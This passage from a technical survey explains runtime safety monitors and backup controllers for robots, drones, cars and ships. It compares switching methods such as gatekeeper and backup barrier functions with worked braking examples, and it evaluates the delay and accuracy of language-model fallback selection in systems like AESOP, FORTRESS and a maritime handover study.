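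The end region makes a short simulation sufficient. Suppose the monitor checked only that braking would prevent a collision for the next half second. The robot, moving at 2 metres per second and 0.8 metres from the person, would pass this check because it would travel only 0.75 metres in that time. But it would still be moving at 1 metre per second with 5 centimetres left, and would hit the person.

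A simulation that runs until the robot stops does not have this gap. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove the general case, in which the simulated path is safe until it reaches the end region, the backup then holds the system there, and the whole region is safe. Their definition lets the safe region change over time, so the end region must also stay safe over time. A spot that a forklift will cross in ten seconds does not qualify if the robot will still be standing there.

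If a robot starts with a gap of 5 metres and moves at 2 metres per second, the deadline formula in the second section gives 2.0 seconds as the latest safe time to switch, when the gap has shrunk to 1 metre. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds needs a small margin, because the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor can let the main controller continue until the next check only if the gap is at least 1.2 metres. At 1.1 metres the robot must brake at once, although it could have safely continued for another 0.05 seconds.

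The 1.2-metre distance is based on the main controller holding the robot's speed constant between checks. If the controller could accelerate the robot at 1 metre per second squared, the robot would need 1.31 metres. A monitor can predict what a simple main controller will do next by simulating it. It usually cannot do this for a neural network whose commands depend on future camera images, so it has to allow for the worst command the network could give.

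### Three ways to use the test

*Model predictive shielding* checks at every control interval whether the main controller may continue for one more. The monitor simulates the main controller for that interval and the backup from then on. If the whole path is safe and ends in the end region, the main controller keeps control until the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous check showed that the backup would work from this point. In the braking example, the check passes at 1.9 seconds, when the gap is 1.2 metres, and fails at 2.0 seconds, when the gap is 1 metre. The robot then brakes and stops just short of the person.

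The *gatekeeper* method runs the same simulation for many possible switching times and chooses the latest one that works. It starts with the longest time allowed, say ten seconds, and tries shorter ones until the path that follows the task and then the backup is safe. In the braking example, it finds 2.0 seconds at the first check. It can then count down from that time and search again only when it needs a new result. The search is fast because it varies only one number, the switching time. Agrawal and Panagou tested the method on aircraft that had to fly in formation while avoiding obstacles and weapon ranges. It found close-to-optimal solutions in 1% of the time that a general-purpose optimiser needed.

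*Backup control barrier functions* adjust the main controller's command instead of choosing between two controllers. The monitor simulates the backup from the current state and records the smallest safety margin along the way. It then limits how fast this margin may shrink, and tightens the limit as the margin gets smaller. A small optimisation finds the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested. The backup never has to run, because the monitor uses it only to calculate the limit.

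In the braking example, the margin is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the rule is that the margin may shrink each second by no more than its current size. At a constant 2 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 2 metres per second, which the rule allows until *h* falls to 2 metres, at a gap of 3 metres. If the robot were still moving at that speed when the gap was 2 metres, *h* would be 1 metre and it would have to brake at 1 metre per second squared. At a gap of 1 metre, it would have to brake as hard as it can. The full method applies such a limit at many points along the simulated manoeuvre, which can make it stricter than this example.

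| Method | What it decides at each check | What the robot does from 5 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | Whether the task may continue for one more interval | Keeps its speed for 2.0 s, then brakes fully |
| gatekeeper | The latest time at which the backup will still work | Sets the switch for 2.0 s at the first check, then brakes fully |
| Backup control barrier functions | The smallest change that makes the command acceptable | Starts to slow down after 1.0 s |

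Slowing down early is gentler on the load and may avoid an emergency stop if the person walks away. However, the robot loses time whenever it passes somebody at a distance that would have been safe at full speed.

### How often each method interferes

Kim and colleagues compare the methods by the states in which each leaves the main controller's command unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper does so in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided that gatekeeper searches at least one control interval ahead. This holds because the single switching time that model predictive shielding tests is among those that gatekeeper searches.

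The relation to backup control barrier functions is looser. If the barrier method would leave the command unchanged in a state and in all nearby recoverable states, gatekeeper also accepts that state. The main controller can then run briefly without leaving the recoverable set, which gives gatekeeper a valid switching time. The proof does not cover states on the edge of the region where the barrier method leaves commands unchanged.

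The difference can decide whether a robot finishes its task. In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. A pocket in the side wall offered shelter, and the robot was also safe once it reached its goal. The results are averages over five trials:

| Method | Main controller left unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
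|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier functions | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |

Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel produced the same behaviour in 1.30 milliseconds, so its longer search need not slow the monitor down.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the other robots kept turning back. Suppose the goal is 9 metres from the pocket, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, and the corridor stays clear for eight seconds. After four seconds the robot has covered 6 metres and needs four more seconds to return to the pocket. Model predictive shielding turns it around at this point because one more step would leave it too little time to return, even though the goal is only two seconds ahead. gatekeeper lets the robot continue because it can reach the goal in those two seconds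 and stay there.

However, after the fourth second the robot can no longer retreat. If the main controller crashes in the fifth second and the backup turns back towards the pocket, the obstacle will hit the robot. gatekeeper's later switch is therefore safe only if some component reliably carries out the part of the task before the switch. Agrawal and Panagou have the system commit to a complete trajectory, which a low-level controller tracks. If that controller runs separately from the planner, this protects the robot when the planner crashes, but not when a motor fails. Model predictive shielding makes less progress but ensures at every check that the robot can still retreat, so it is the better choice if the main controller could fail at any moment.

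All three methods can be too cautious because they judge a task by whether the backup would work, even if the task itself is safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup". In a simulated highway test, a car's lane was clear, another vehicle was in the next lane, and the backup was to move to the empty lane beyond it. Model predictive shielding and backup control barrier functions forced an unnecessary lane change. They left the main controller alone only 67.5% and 60.8% of the time, respectively, compared with 100% for gatekeeper. But gatekeeper loses this advantage if it searches too short a period or tries too few switching times. All three methods also perform worse with a poor backup or an inaccurate model of the machine.

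### Checking a backup that nobody has proved

These methods assume that engineers know a backup that can keep the system in its end region. Black-box Simplex, introduced in the first section, does not. Mehmood and colleagues have the decision module check each plan that the backup produces:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup extends that command into a complete sequence that should bring the system to safety.
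3. The decision module simulates the sequence, allowing for every disturbance in the model.
4. If the sequence is safe, and stays safe when its last command repeats forever, the module stores it in place of the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from storage.

For the warehouse robot, such a sequence might be to roll for 0.1 seconds, brake for one second and then keep the brakes on. As long as each new sequence passes the check, the robot carries out only the first command, which comes from the main controller. If a sequence fails, the robot continues with the stored sequence and brakes.

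The same rule applies if a calculation takes too long, so this design has an answer ready when the control period ends. A neural network can therefore plan the backup manoeuvre even if it isn't guaranteed to finish in time. Its speed matters only because a late plan can make the robot stop unnecessarily.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, as long as it starts with a safe command sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new sequence would also keep the system safe, so they prove a second theorem about when the main controller keeps full control. It does so if its commands always leave a way to safety, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real components will rarely meet all these conditions, and each shortfall causes unnecessary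 interventions.

In the largest F-16 example, 15 simulated aircraft flew across a circle towards one another. The checks kept them 1,500 feet apart, and the aircraft circled as if on a roundabout, which nobody had programmed them to do. The same neural networks caused a collision when used directly.

The approach moves much of the difficulty into the simulation. A stored sequence does not react to events, so the check has to cover everything that could happen while it runs. If the brakes might be 20% weaker, the robot's braking distance could grow from 1 metre to 1.25 metres, and the module has to reject any sequence that leaves less than that for stopping. Mehmood and colleagues say whether the architecture is practical depends on how fast such calculations can run.

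### Computing the safe set in advance

A test based on one particular backup can reject states from which another manoeuvre could keep the system safe. If the test considers only braking, it rejects a gap of 0.9 metres when the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second, although the robot might be able to steer around the person. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set, which includes every state from which some control could keep the system safe.

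The calculation works backwards in time on a grid that covers all possible states. Each grid point starts with its current safety margin, which is negative if the state breaks a limit. The computer then goes back one short time step. For every point, it finds the control that leads to the best margin, assuming the worst disturbance, and records that margin if it is lower than the one already there. It repeats this step until the values stop changing. Every point that still has a non-negative value belongs to the safe set. The method's name comes from the differential equation it approximately solves.

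For a robot that can only speed up and brake in a straight line, the result is the familiar condition *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. The state has only two variables, and a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. Every additional variable multiplies that number by 100. The table assumes a computer that can process a billion points per second:

| Variables in the state | Grid points | Time for one backward step |
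|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

A drone with four rotors needs 12 variables to describe its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, so engineers can compute the exact set of safe states for simplified models but not for the full drone. Testing a backup manoeuvre takes much less computation because the monitor simulates only the path from the machine's current state, not from every possible state.

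Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the exact result. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, note that such networks inevitably make errors, which weakens the guarantee. Their method compares the network's predictions with what happens and adjusts the switching rule accordingly. This can correct a network that is regularly too optimistic, but only after errors have occurred, so a single large error just before a collision would leave no time to adjust.

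*SCRAMPPI* (2026) uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to keep a recovery manoeuvre available while a planner pursues the task. The planner tries many random command sequences, discards those from which the system could not recover, and averages the rest. The average can still be unsafe. For example, if one sequence passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes straight into it. The method therefore checks the averaged command too and, if it fails, tries the first command of the best remaining sequence. Once recovery begins, the time allowed for it counts down without restarting at each update, because restarting would let the system keep putting off its return to safety.

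### Certifying the way back

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a backup in advance but keep the check during operation very simple. They start with a trusted recovery controller and a path for it to follow, such as a cautious line around a racetrack. They then compute a tube of states around this path. From anywhere in the tube, the controller can bring the machine back to the path, reducing the distance by at least a fixed percentage per second and keeping the machine within its safety limits. As in Simplex, the main controller needs no certificate.

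The rate of return also determines how much disturbance the machine can withstand. Near the edge of the tube, the recovery controller pulls the machine inwards at a known minimum speed. If wind or errors in the model push it outwards more slowly than that, the machine cannot leave the tube. The monitor only has to calculate the machine's distance from the path and compare it with the tube's radius. In a two-variable example, the tube covered 82.9% of the exact Hamilton-Jacobi safe set, a modest loss for such a quick test.

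To decide when to switch, the monitor predicts where the main controller will take the machine and finds when it would first leave the tube. Switching at any time before then is safe, but the monitor looks for a moment when the machine is close to the recovery path, switching brings a clear benefit, and the commands do not change too abruptly. A poor choice makes the handover less smooth but not less safe. The monitor ignores any later return to the tube, because the machine would have no certified way back while outside it. It also keeps checking the measured state, so the guarantee does not depend on the prediction being right.

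Berrueta and colleagues first tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size as quickly as possible. The main controller's plan assumed a radius of 0.30 metres, while the real obstacle measured between 0.66 and 0.80 metres from its centre. The recovery path assumed the full 0.80 metres. They ran 20 trials with gusts of wind:

| Method | Safe arrivals | Average flight time | Closest distance to obstacle |
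|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control barrier function | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Backup control barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 0.227 m |
| Recoverability | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 0.146 m |

The ordinary barrier function failed because it enforced the wrong obstacle size, so its 20 collisions are weak evidence of how it would perform with correct information. Comparing recoverability with the backup barrier function is fairer, because both used the same recovery controller and maximum obstacle size. Recoverability was 22.5% faster but passed closer to the obstacle. In seven trials, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching immediately recovered it every time.

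They then tried the method on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. The main controller followed an aggressive line that the tyres could not always hold on the wet track, while the recovery controller followed a more cautious one. Their model allowed half a second for the recovery controller to take over, in which the car could travel up to 10 metres. The monitor therefore predicted five seconds ahead. To rule out false alarms, it acted only if successive updates, about a tenth of a second apart, predicted a problem at a consistent place. In one case, it predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds later, which left 0.93 seconds before the predicted violation.

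The car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes. The researchers added its sideways error in metres to the rate of change of that error in metres per second, and the median sum fell from 0.38 before the switch to 0.04 afterwards. But even the largest sum before a switch, 0.80, corresponds to a state inside the tube, so the test did not show what happens at the tube's edge. The car's computer only approximated the full calculation, and the researchers did not run another method for comparison. The theory covers only a single switch to the recovery controller. The car evidently went back to the aggressive line between recoveries, but Berrueta and colleagues say that a certified rule for returning still has to be developed.

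### Stopping among other cars

A car's monitor has to account for what other drivers might do. In an approach that Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed at the Technical University of Munich, the car calculates every position that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. It follows the next part of its intended route only if it has found a fail-safe trajectory that branches off at the end of that part, avoids all those positions and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. If it cannot find a new fail-safe trajectory in time, it follows the last one it verified.

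Suppose the car follows another at 20 metres per second, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car needs 0.3 seconds to react, it has to stay at least 6 metres behind, because it covers that distance before it starts to brake. If worn tyres limit its braking to 6 metres per second squared, it needs 14.3 metres. Any closer than that, it could hit the car in front if that car braked as hard as possible.

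Assuming that other drivers follow the rules of the road keeps the approach from being too cautious. A car that allowed for every physically possible movement could never pass oncoming traffic, since any driver might swerve across the line. But the assumption also means the approach can guarantee only that the car will not cause an accident. A driver who is speeding or asleep could still hit the car after it has stopped, as happened to some of the robotaxis in Wuhan.

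### Stopping in a tight space

A robot in a building may have to stop within a few centimetres of its target, for example to avoid blocking a door. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, require proof that everywhere the robot could stop lies within the permitted area. If the area extends 5 centimetres in each direction from its centre and the stopping position is uncertain by 3 centimetres, the planner may aim no more than 2 centimetres from the centre. If the uncertainty is 6 centimetres, no target point will work and the robot needs a more precise way to stop. When a plan fails only because of its final position, the planner shifts the last manoeuvre and checks the whole plan again.

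The proof also has to cover emergency stops before the end of the route, because a fault can occur while the robot is halfway through a doorway, where its corners swing out as it turns. Zheng and colleagues require safe braking from every point at which the monitor might intervene. Stopping early keeps people safe but leaves the robot's task unfinished.

The planner was tested on 139 tasks derived from real floor plans, in which a robot 62 centimetres wide had to pass through a door, turn and stop. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres and 15 seconds to plan, it certified 61 tasks, compared with 44 for a simpler version. With 5 seconds to plan, it certified only 20. An existing route planner found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of these led to a certificate in time. Some of the others may have failed because the test first converted each route into a standard form, so a failure did not necessarily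 mean that the route was unsafe.

These planning times are far too long for an emergency, so a robot would have to obtain the certificate before it sets off. It can then brake at once if something goes wrong. A robot that plans its next move while driving must also leave enough room to stop before the end of its certified route in case no new certificate arrives. Similarly, a system that waits for a slow learned model has to keep every fallback the model might select available until the model produces its output.

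### Switching too early

The methods so far guard against switching too late, but a backup can also take over when the main controller could have handled the problem. Some controllers are designed to adapt to faults. If a drone's propeller loses part of its thrust, the drone tilts while the controller estimates the remaining thrust, then levels out once the controller has adjusted. A monitor that reacts to the tilt alone would switch to the backup before the controller had adjusted. If the monitor also latches, meaning that it does not return control to the main controller, the drone has to land even though it could have finished its flight.

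In June 2026, researchers proposed a remedy called the recovery-deadline certificate. It gives the adapting controller a limited time to recover, and the backup takes over if the controller doesn't recover by then. The limit is hard to choose because a longer one cuts off fewer controllers that are about to recover but leaves a failing controller in charge for longer.

The certificate uses a statistical method called split conformal prediction, which sets a limit from a separate sample of test results. Applied to recovery times, it works roughly as follows. Engineers cause *n* faults from which the controller recovers and sort the recovery times from shortest to longest. If they are willing to cut off a share *α* of successful recoveries, they choose the time at position

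*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 99 test faults and *α* = 5%, *k* is 95. If the 95th shortest recovery took 1.4 seconds, the controller gets 1.4 seconds to recover. With fewer than 19 test faults, *k* would be larger than *n*, so the method could not give a finite time at the 5% level.

Under the statistical bound, a controller that would recover from the next fault has at least a 95% chance of doing so within the time limit. The recovery times need not follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, but the new fault must come from the same mix of faults and conditions as the test faults. If engineers tested only worn propellers, the bound does not cover a broken one. The 95% is an average over all the faults from which the controller would recover, so recovery might almost never exceed the limit after a common, mild fault but usually exceed it after a rare, severe one.

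The bound covers only how often the backup would interrupt a successful recovery, and does not guarantee that waiting is safe. A controller that never recovers could crash the drone after half a second, before the 1.4 seconds are up. The monitor therefore still needs the hard limit from the start of this section, and must switch at that limit or after 1.4 seconds, whichever comes first.

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller has the same 1.4-second limit and is adapting to a fault while the robot moves towards a person at 2 metres per second. If the person is 5 metres away, the robot can safely wait up to 2.0 seconds before switching to the backup, so the controller can use its full 1.4 seconds. If the person is 3 metres away, the robot must start braking after one second. This interrupts any recovery that needs longer, so when people are close, the backup may cut off more than 5% of the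 recoveries that would have succeeded.

The hard limit also has to account for the fault. If the fault has halved the robot's braking power, the latest safe switch from 5 metres away comes after 1.5 seconds instead of 2.0. If the monitor has not yet determined whether the brakes are affected, it has to assume that they are, which gives the controller less time to adapt while the fault is still poorly understood.

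## Choosing a fallback with language and vision models

The checks in the previous section treat a landing place as safe if a drone can reach it in time and stay there without hitting anything. A flat roof passes these checks even if the building is on fire. Engineers can train a detector for burning roofs, but it won't detect a crowd on the next roof or a crane swinging a load overhead. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, call these semantic failures, because the danger depends on what things in the scene mean and not only on the drone's position and speed.

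Such failures are the best argument for letting a learned model choose the fallback as a hazard arises. Designers cannot list every hazard, partly because harmless things can become dangerous in combination. A legged robot can safely pass a ladder, but if it bumps into one with a person on it, the person may fall. A hundred kinds of object form 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 groups of three, far too many to write rules for. Language models and vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) learn from data that covers much of ordinary life, so they can often recognise dangers that no engineer thought of.

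Language and vision models may return an answer after the deadline for choosing a fallback. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 47 metres while it waits 19 seconds for an answer, and by then it may have passed every place where it could have landed.

### Keeping several routes open

Sinha and colleagues designed a system called AESOP to deal with this delay, and later systems build on it. Engineers first give the drone a set of recovery regions, such as a field or a car park, where it can land and stay.

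During the flight, a fast anomaly detector compares the drone's camera images with records of normal flights. Software turns each image into a list of objects, and a small language model turns that list into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. If none of the records is similar enough, the detector raises an alarm. Both steps together take about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer.

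An alarm means only that the scene is unusual. AESOP therefore sends the description to a larger, slower language model, which selects one of the recovery regions or lets the drone continue. In one trial flight, a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the slow model correctly let the drone continue.

While the query runs, a planner keeps the recovery regions within reach. It computes a separate route to each region but makes all the routes start with the same *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the slow model may take. If *u*ᵢ(*k*) is the command at step *k* on the route to region *i*, the constraint is:

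*u*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ⱼ(*k*) for all regions *i* and *j* and each of the first *K* steps

The drone can fly this shared stretch before it knows which region the model will select, then take the branch to that region when the answer arrives. Each route must also reach its region within a fixed planning time *T*, which is longer than *K*. Before any alarm, the task route has to share only its first command with the recovery routes, so the drone can continue its delivery while keeping a recovery route available.

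The time a model takes to answer limits which fallbacks a robot can still reach. In a simplified example, a drone flies at up to 1.5 metres per second and must reach one of two landing sites, 12 metres apart, within ten seconds of an alarm. If the model may take four seconds, the drone has six left and can cover 9 metres, so it must stay within 9 metres of both sites while it waits. If the model may take seven seconds, the drone can cover only 4.5 metres afterwards, and no point is that close to both sites, so the planner has to give up one before it queries the model. The longest delay that keeps both sites available is six seconds.

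Sinha and colleagues prove that if suitable routes exist at the start, the drone always stays within its physical limits and has at least one recovery route. If the model selects a region, the drone arrives there within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm and stays. The proof works because the rest of each route remains valid after the drone flies the first step. Before an alarm, the planner can extend every route by one step, since a drone that reaches a recovery region can always stay there. After an alarm, the planner stops extending the routes, so the drone cannot keep delaying its landing.

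The proof assumes that the slow model answers within *K* steps and that the drone moves exactly as the planner predicts. The second assumption did not quite hold in the team's trial, where the planner did not account for the upward push of air near a surface. The drone made a small jump before it landed. The proof also guarantees only one recovery route, which would leave the model with no choice to make, so in simulations the team required the planner to keep at least two.

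In 500 simulated flights, a hazard appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone reached the region the model had selected every time. A planner that kept recovery routes available but ignored the model's response delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the model had answered succeeded in 15%. Both continued the delivery while waiting for the answer, and by then the drone often could no longer reach the selected region. AESOP's perfect score was expected because the simulation met the assumptions of its proof, so the more informative result is how often recovery failed when the planner ignored the delay.

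### When the answer comes late

The simulation allowed the slow model 1.5 seconds, a figure taken from another team's work with GPT-4. Sinha and colleagues' own measurements are very different:

| Component | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 0.023 s | 0.019 s |
| Object detector | 0.025 s | 0.002 s |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.005 s |
| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 0.08 s |
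| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 3.10 s | 0.85 s |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.88 s | 3.92 s |

The first four ran on the drone's computer, and the last two ran over the internet. GPT-4's average time is nearly 13 times what the simulation allowed and almost five times the four seconds the simulated drone had for its whole recovery. The 500 flights therefore do not show that AESOP would work with GPT-4 reasoning step by step.

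For the trial with a real drone, the team used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo. They queried it 500 times beforehand and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, within which 95% of the answers arrived. They kept the drone below 1 metre per second and let it plan ten seconds ahead. Its task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, it landed on a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone.

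Every answer in the trial arrived on time, but this is weak evidence that future answers will too. Three situations needed the slow model. If the team flew each of them once, they would have had an 86% chance of seeing no late answer even if one in twenty answers arrived late. A designer who needs a guarantee has to plan for the slowest answer.

Sinha and colleagues leave open what AESOP should do when an answer is late. The drone could fly to a region chosen in advance if no answer has arrived after *K* steps. The proof would still hold, because the planner keeps a route to that region available throughout the wait. The drone would lose only the benefit of the model's judgement.

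Using a faster model has a price as well. In a test with written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, the models had to decide whether each scene called for a fallback:

| Model | Hazards missed | Harmless scenes treated as hazards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering at once | 3% | 54% |

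GPT-4 missed three times as many hazards when it answered at once as when it reasoned first. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed very few when it answered at once, but only because it classified more than half of the harmless scenes as dangerous.

Running the model on board would remove network delays, and giving it its own processor and a cap on the length of its answers would make its delay more predictable. If it generated 20 words a second and could write at most 60, it would need up to three seconds, plus the time to process the input. Lowering the cap to ten words would save up to two and a half seconds, but the test above suggests that hurrying the answer could make it worse. Onboard models also have to be small. The only small model in that test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was right 52% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Small models have improved a lot since then, so a designer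 has to measure both accuracy and delay on the vehicle's own computer.

The acceptable delay depends on whether the vehicle can wait safely. A drone with a charged battery can hover for 19 seconds if nothing threatens it, and a small aircraft can circle. A car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot wait safely, so it has to begin an ordinary fallback while the model is still running.

### Asking before the emergency

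*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the wait for slow models by querying them before anything goes wrong. Engineers only have to describe suitable recovery regions in words, such as empty flat roofs, instead of marking every one by hand.

During normal operation, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit the description, and FORTRESS converts them into coordinates and stores them. Another model lists likely kinds of danger in the surroundings, such as heat or people nearby. FORTRESS compares the embedding of each danger with those of scenes known to be safe. If a new scene is closer to a danger than nearly all the safe scenes are, FORTRESS treats it as dangerous.

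When a monitor raises the alarm, the planner searches for a route to one of the stored places. It scores each route by its most dangerous point, so a brief pass through a fire counts against a route even if the rest is harmless. If every route to a place is too dangerous, the planner tries another place.

In preparation on a drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds on average, listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model, and processing the list took another 4 to 5 seconds. After the alarm, checking for danger took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds on average. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers more than 3 metres in that time, although Ganai and colleagues describe the response as instantaneous. The planner also searches by trying random paths, so some searches take much longer than the average. The drone therefore still needs something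 safe to do while it waits, such as hovering or flying a shared stretch like AESOP's.

Ganai and colleagues tested how well FORTRESS recognises danger when it uses different embedding models, and compared it with models that they queried directly about each scene. The boat and car scenes were synthetic descriptions. The scenes for the legged robot, an ANYmal, came from a real room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes recognised and the share of safe scenes accepted. Guessing would score 50%.

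| Method | Boat | Car | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Direct query to GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Direct query to o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Direct query to o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The best version of FORTRESS beats every direct query in each column, but the best embedding model is different each time. An engineer who chose Voyage AI for its boat results would have scored only 73% on the real robot and missed 41% of the dangerous scenes. A direct query to o4-mini missed none of them, although it rejected 30% of the safe ones. The advantage of FORTRESS therefore depends on choosing the embedding model with data from the robot that will use it. Even Qwen2, the best choice for the legged robot, missed 18% of the dangerous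 scenes.

The trial with the legged robot tested only whether FORTRESS could tell safe things, such as ladders and paint cans, from dangerous ones, such as cables and a person on a ladder. Ganai and colleagues also flew a drone, using FORTRESS to plan landings on model buildings while avoiding areas it associated with heat or construction work. The drone located itself with a motion-capture system, which it would not have over a real city. In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe landings more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not check its route for semantic dangers.

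Stored answers go out of date. Suppose the system requests landing places every 30 seconds and each answer takes 5.8 seconds. Just before a new answer arrives, the stored one describes a roof as it was nearly 36 seconds earlier. In that time, a person can walk 57 metres and the drone can fly 90, so the roof may no longer be empty or within reach. FORTRESS reduces this risk by checking the route against sensor readings taken at the time of the alarm, but a camera cannot show a roof behind another building.

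The list of dangers stays valid for longer, because the kinds of danger on a building site change more slowly than a person's position. But a list made for a building site may leave out the dangers of a harbour, so the system needs a new one when the robot enters a different environment. Ganai and colleagues also point out that FORTRESS uses fixed destinations and keeps a fixed distance from each danger. It cannot yet plan a merge into moving traffic, or stay further from a fire on its downwind side.

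A designer could store a time and position with each landing place and discard any that were recorded too long ago or are too far away. If none are left, the drone would have to slow down or turn back to stay within its recoverable set, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Choosing a manoeuvre until a human takes over

On a ship, the fallback may only have to last until a person takes control. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first global safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code. A 2024 draft required a ship to detect when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. Under the draft, the operator must be able to take control immediately, and the navigation system may not change the voyage plan without approval.

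In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) designed a fallback to fit that draft. They cite experiments with highly automated inland vessels, in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take over even in simple situations, and surveys on merchant ships, which suggest that a handover can take minutes. Operators also performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Remote staff who help robotaxis face a similar problem.

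After an alert, the system takes a single camera image and identifies the water in it. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that leave the water or come too close to its edge. A vision-language model then receives the image with up to 15 numbered paths and selects one, or zero to hold the boat's position. The boat follows the path at one knot (about half a metre per second) until the operator takes the joystick or the alert ends. Unlike AESOP, the system has a default for when the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer. The boat holds its position and the system notifies the operator.

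Holding position is a reasonable default, but it isn't always safe, for example next to a burning boat. To test whether a model could do better, Christensen and colleagues prepared 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a flag that warns of divers, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs with an image-editing model. At least 11 people judged each scene, marking every acceptable option and the one they considered best. Each model made three attempts per scene, and the majority choice counted. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of scenes.

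| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 16.1 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6.7 s |
| GPT-4o | 22 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 5.8 s |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | None |
| Always take the path furthest to the right | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |

The best model chose an action that at least 60% of the judges found acceptable in 27 of the 40 scenes. It made one of the best choices in only four more scenes than a boat that always holds its position. The uncertainty ranges for acceptable choices overlap, at 52% to 80% for the model and 31% to 60% for holding position. The model is probably better than holding position, but 40 scenes are too few to tell by how much.

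The models described the scenes better than they chose paths. Christensen and colleagues had another language model grade the descriptions from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and proposing a suitable response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 in 59 seconds. That gain is too small to justify taking ten times as long when the boat may be in danger. The lowest scores were mostly for diver flags and distant swimmers, which the models overlooked or mistook for buoys.

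In the scenes with fires, a good choice could gradually take the boat further from danger before the operator takes over. Christensen and colleagues simulated the boat's movement along the paths that GPT-5 had selected at its low setting. On average, the boat was 0.3 metres closer to the fire after 10 seconds, 1.1 metres further away after 30 seconds and 3.5 metres further away after a minute. The results after a minute ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Staying on course would have brought the boat 4 metres closer within 10 seconds.

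These times start when the boat begins to move, so they leave out the 16 seconds the model needs to select a path. With that delay, the average gain of 1.1 metres comes 46 seconds after the alert. If an operator takes over within half a minute, the boat would be about where it would have been had it held its position. The model can help much more if the operator needs several minutes, which is more likely when one person supervises many ships.

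In a harbour trial, the whole chain from alert to handover ran five times on a small research vessel called milliAmpère, with a diver flag as the hazard. In the run that Christensen and colleagues describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path along the middle of the channel, away from it. The operator then took over from a control room on shore and docked the boat. The trial showed that the handover works on a real vessel, but it didn't test the anomaly detector, because somebody raised each alert by hand.

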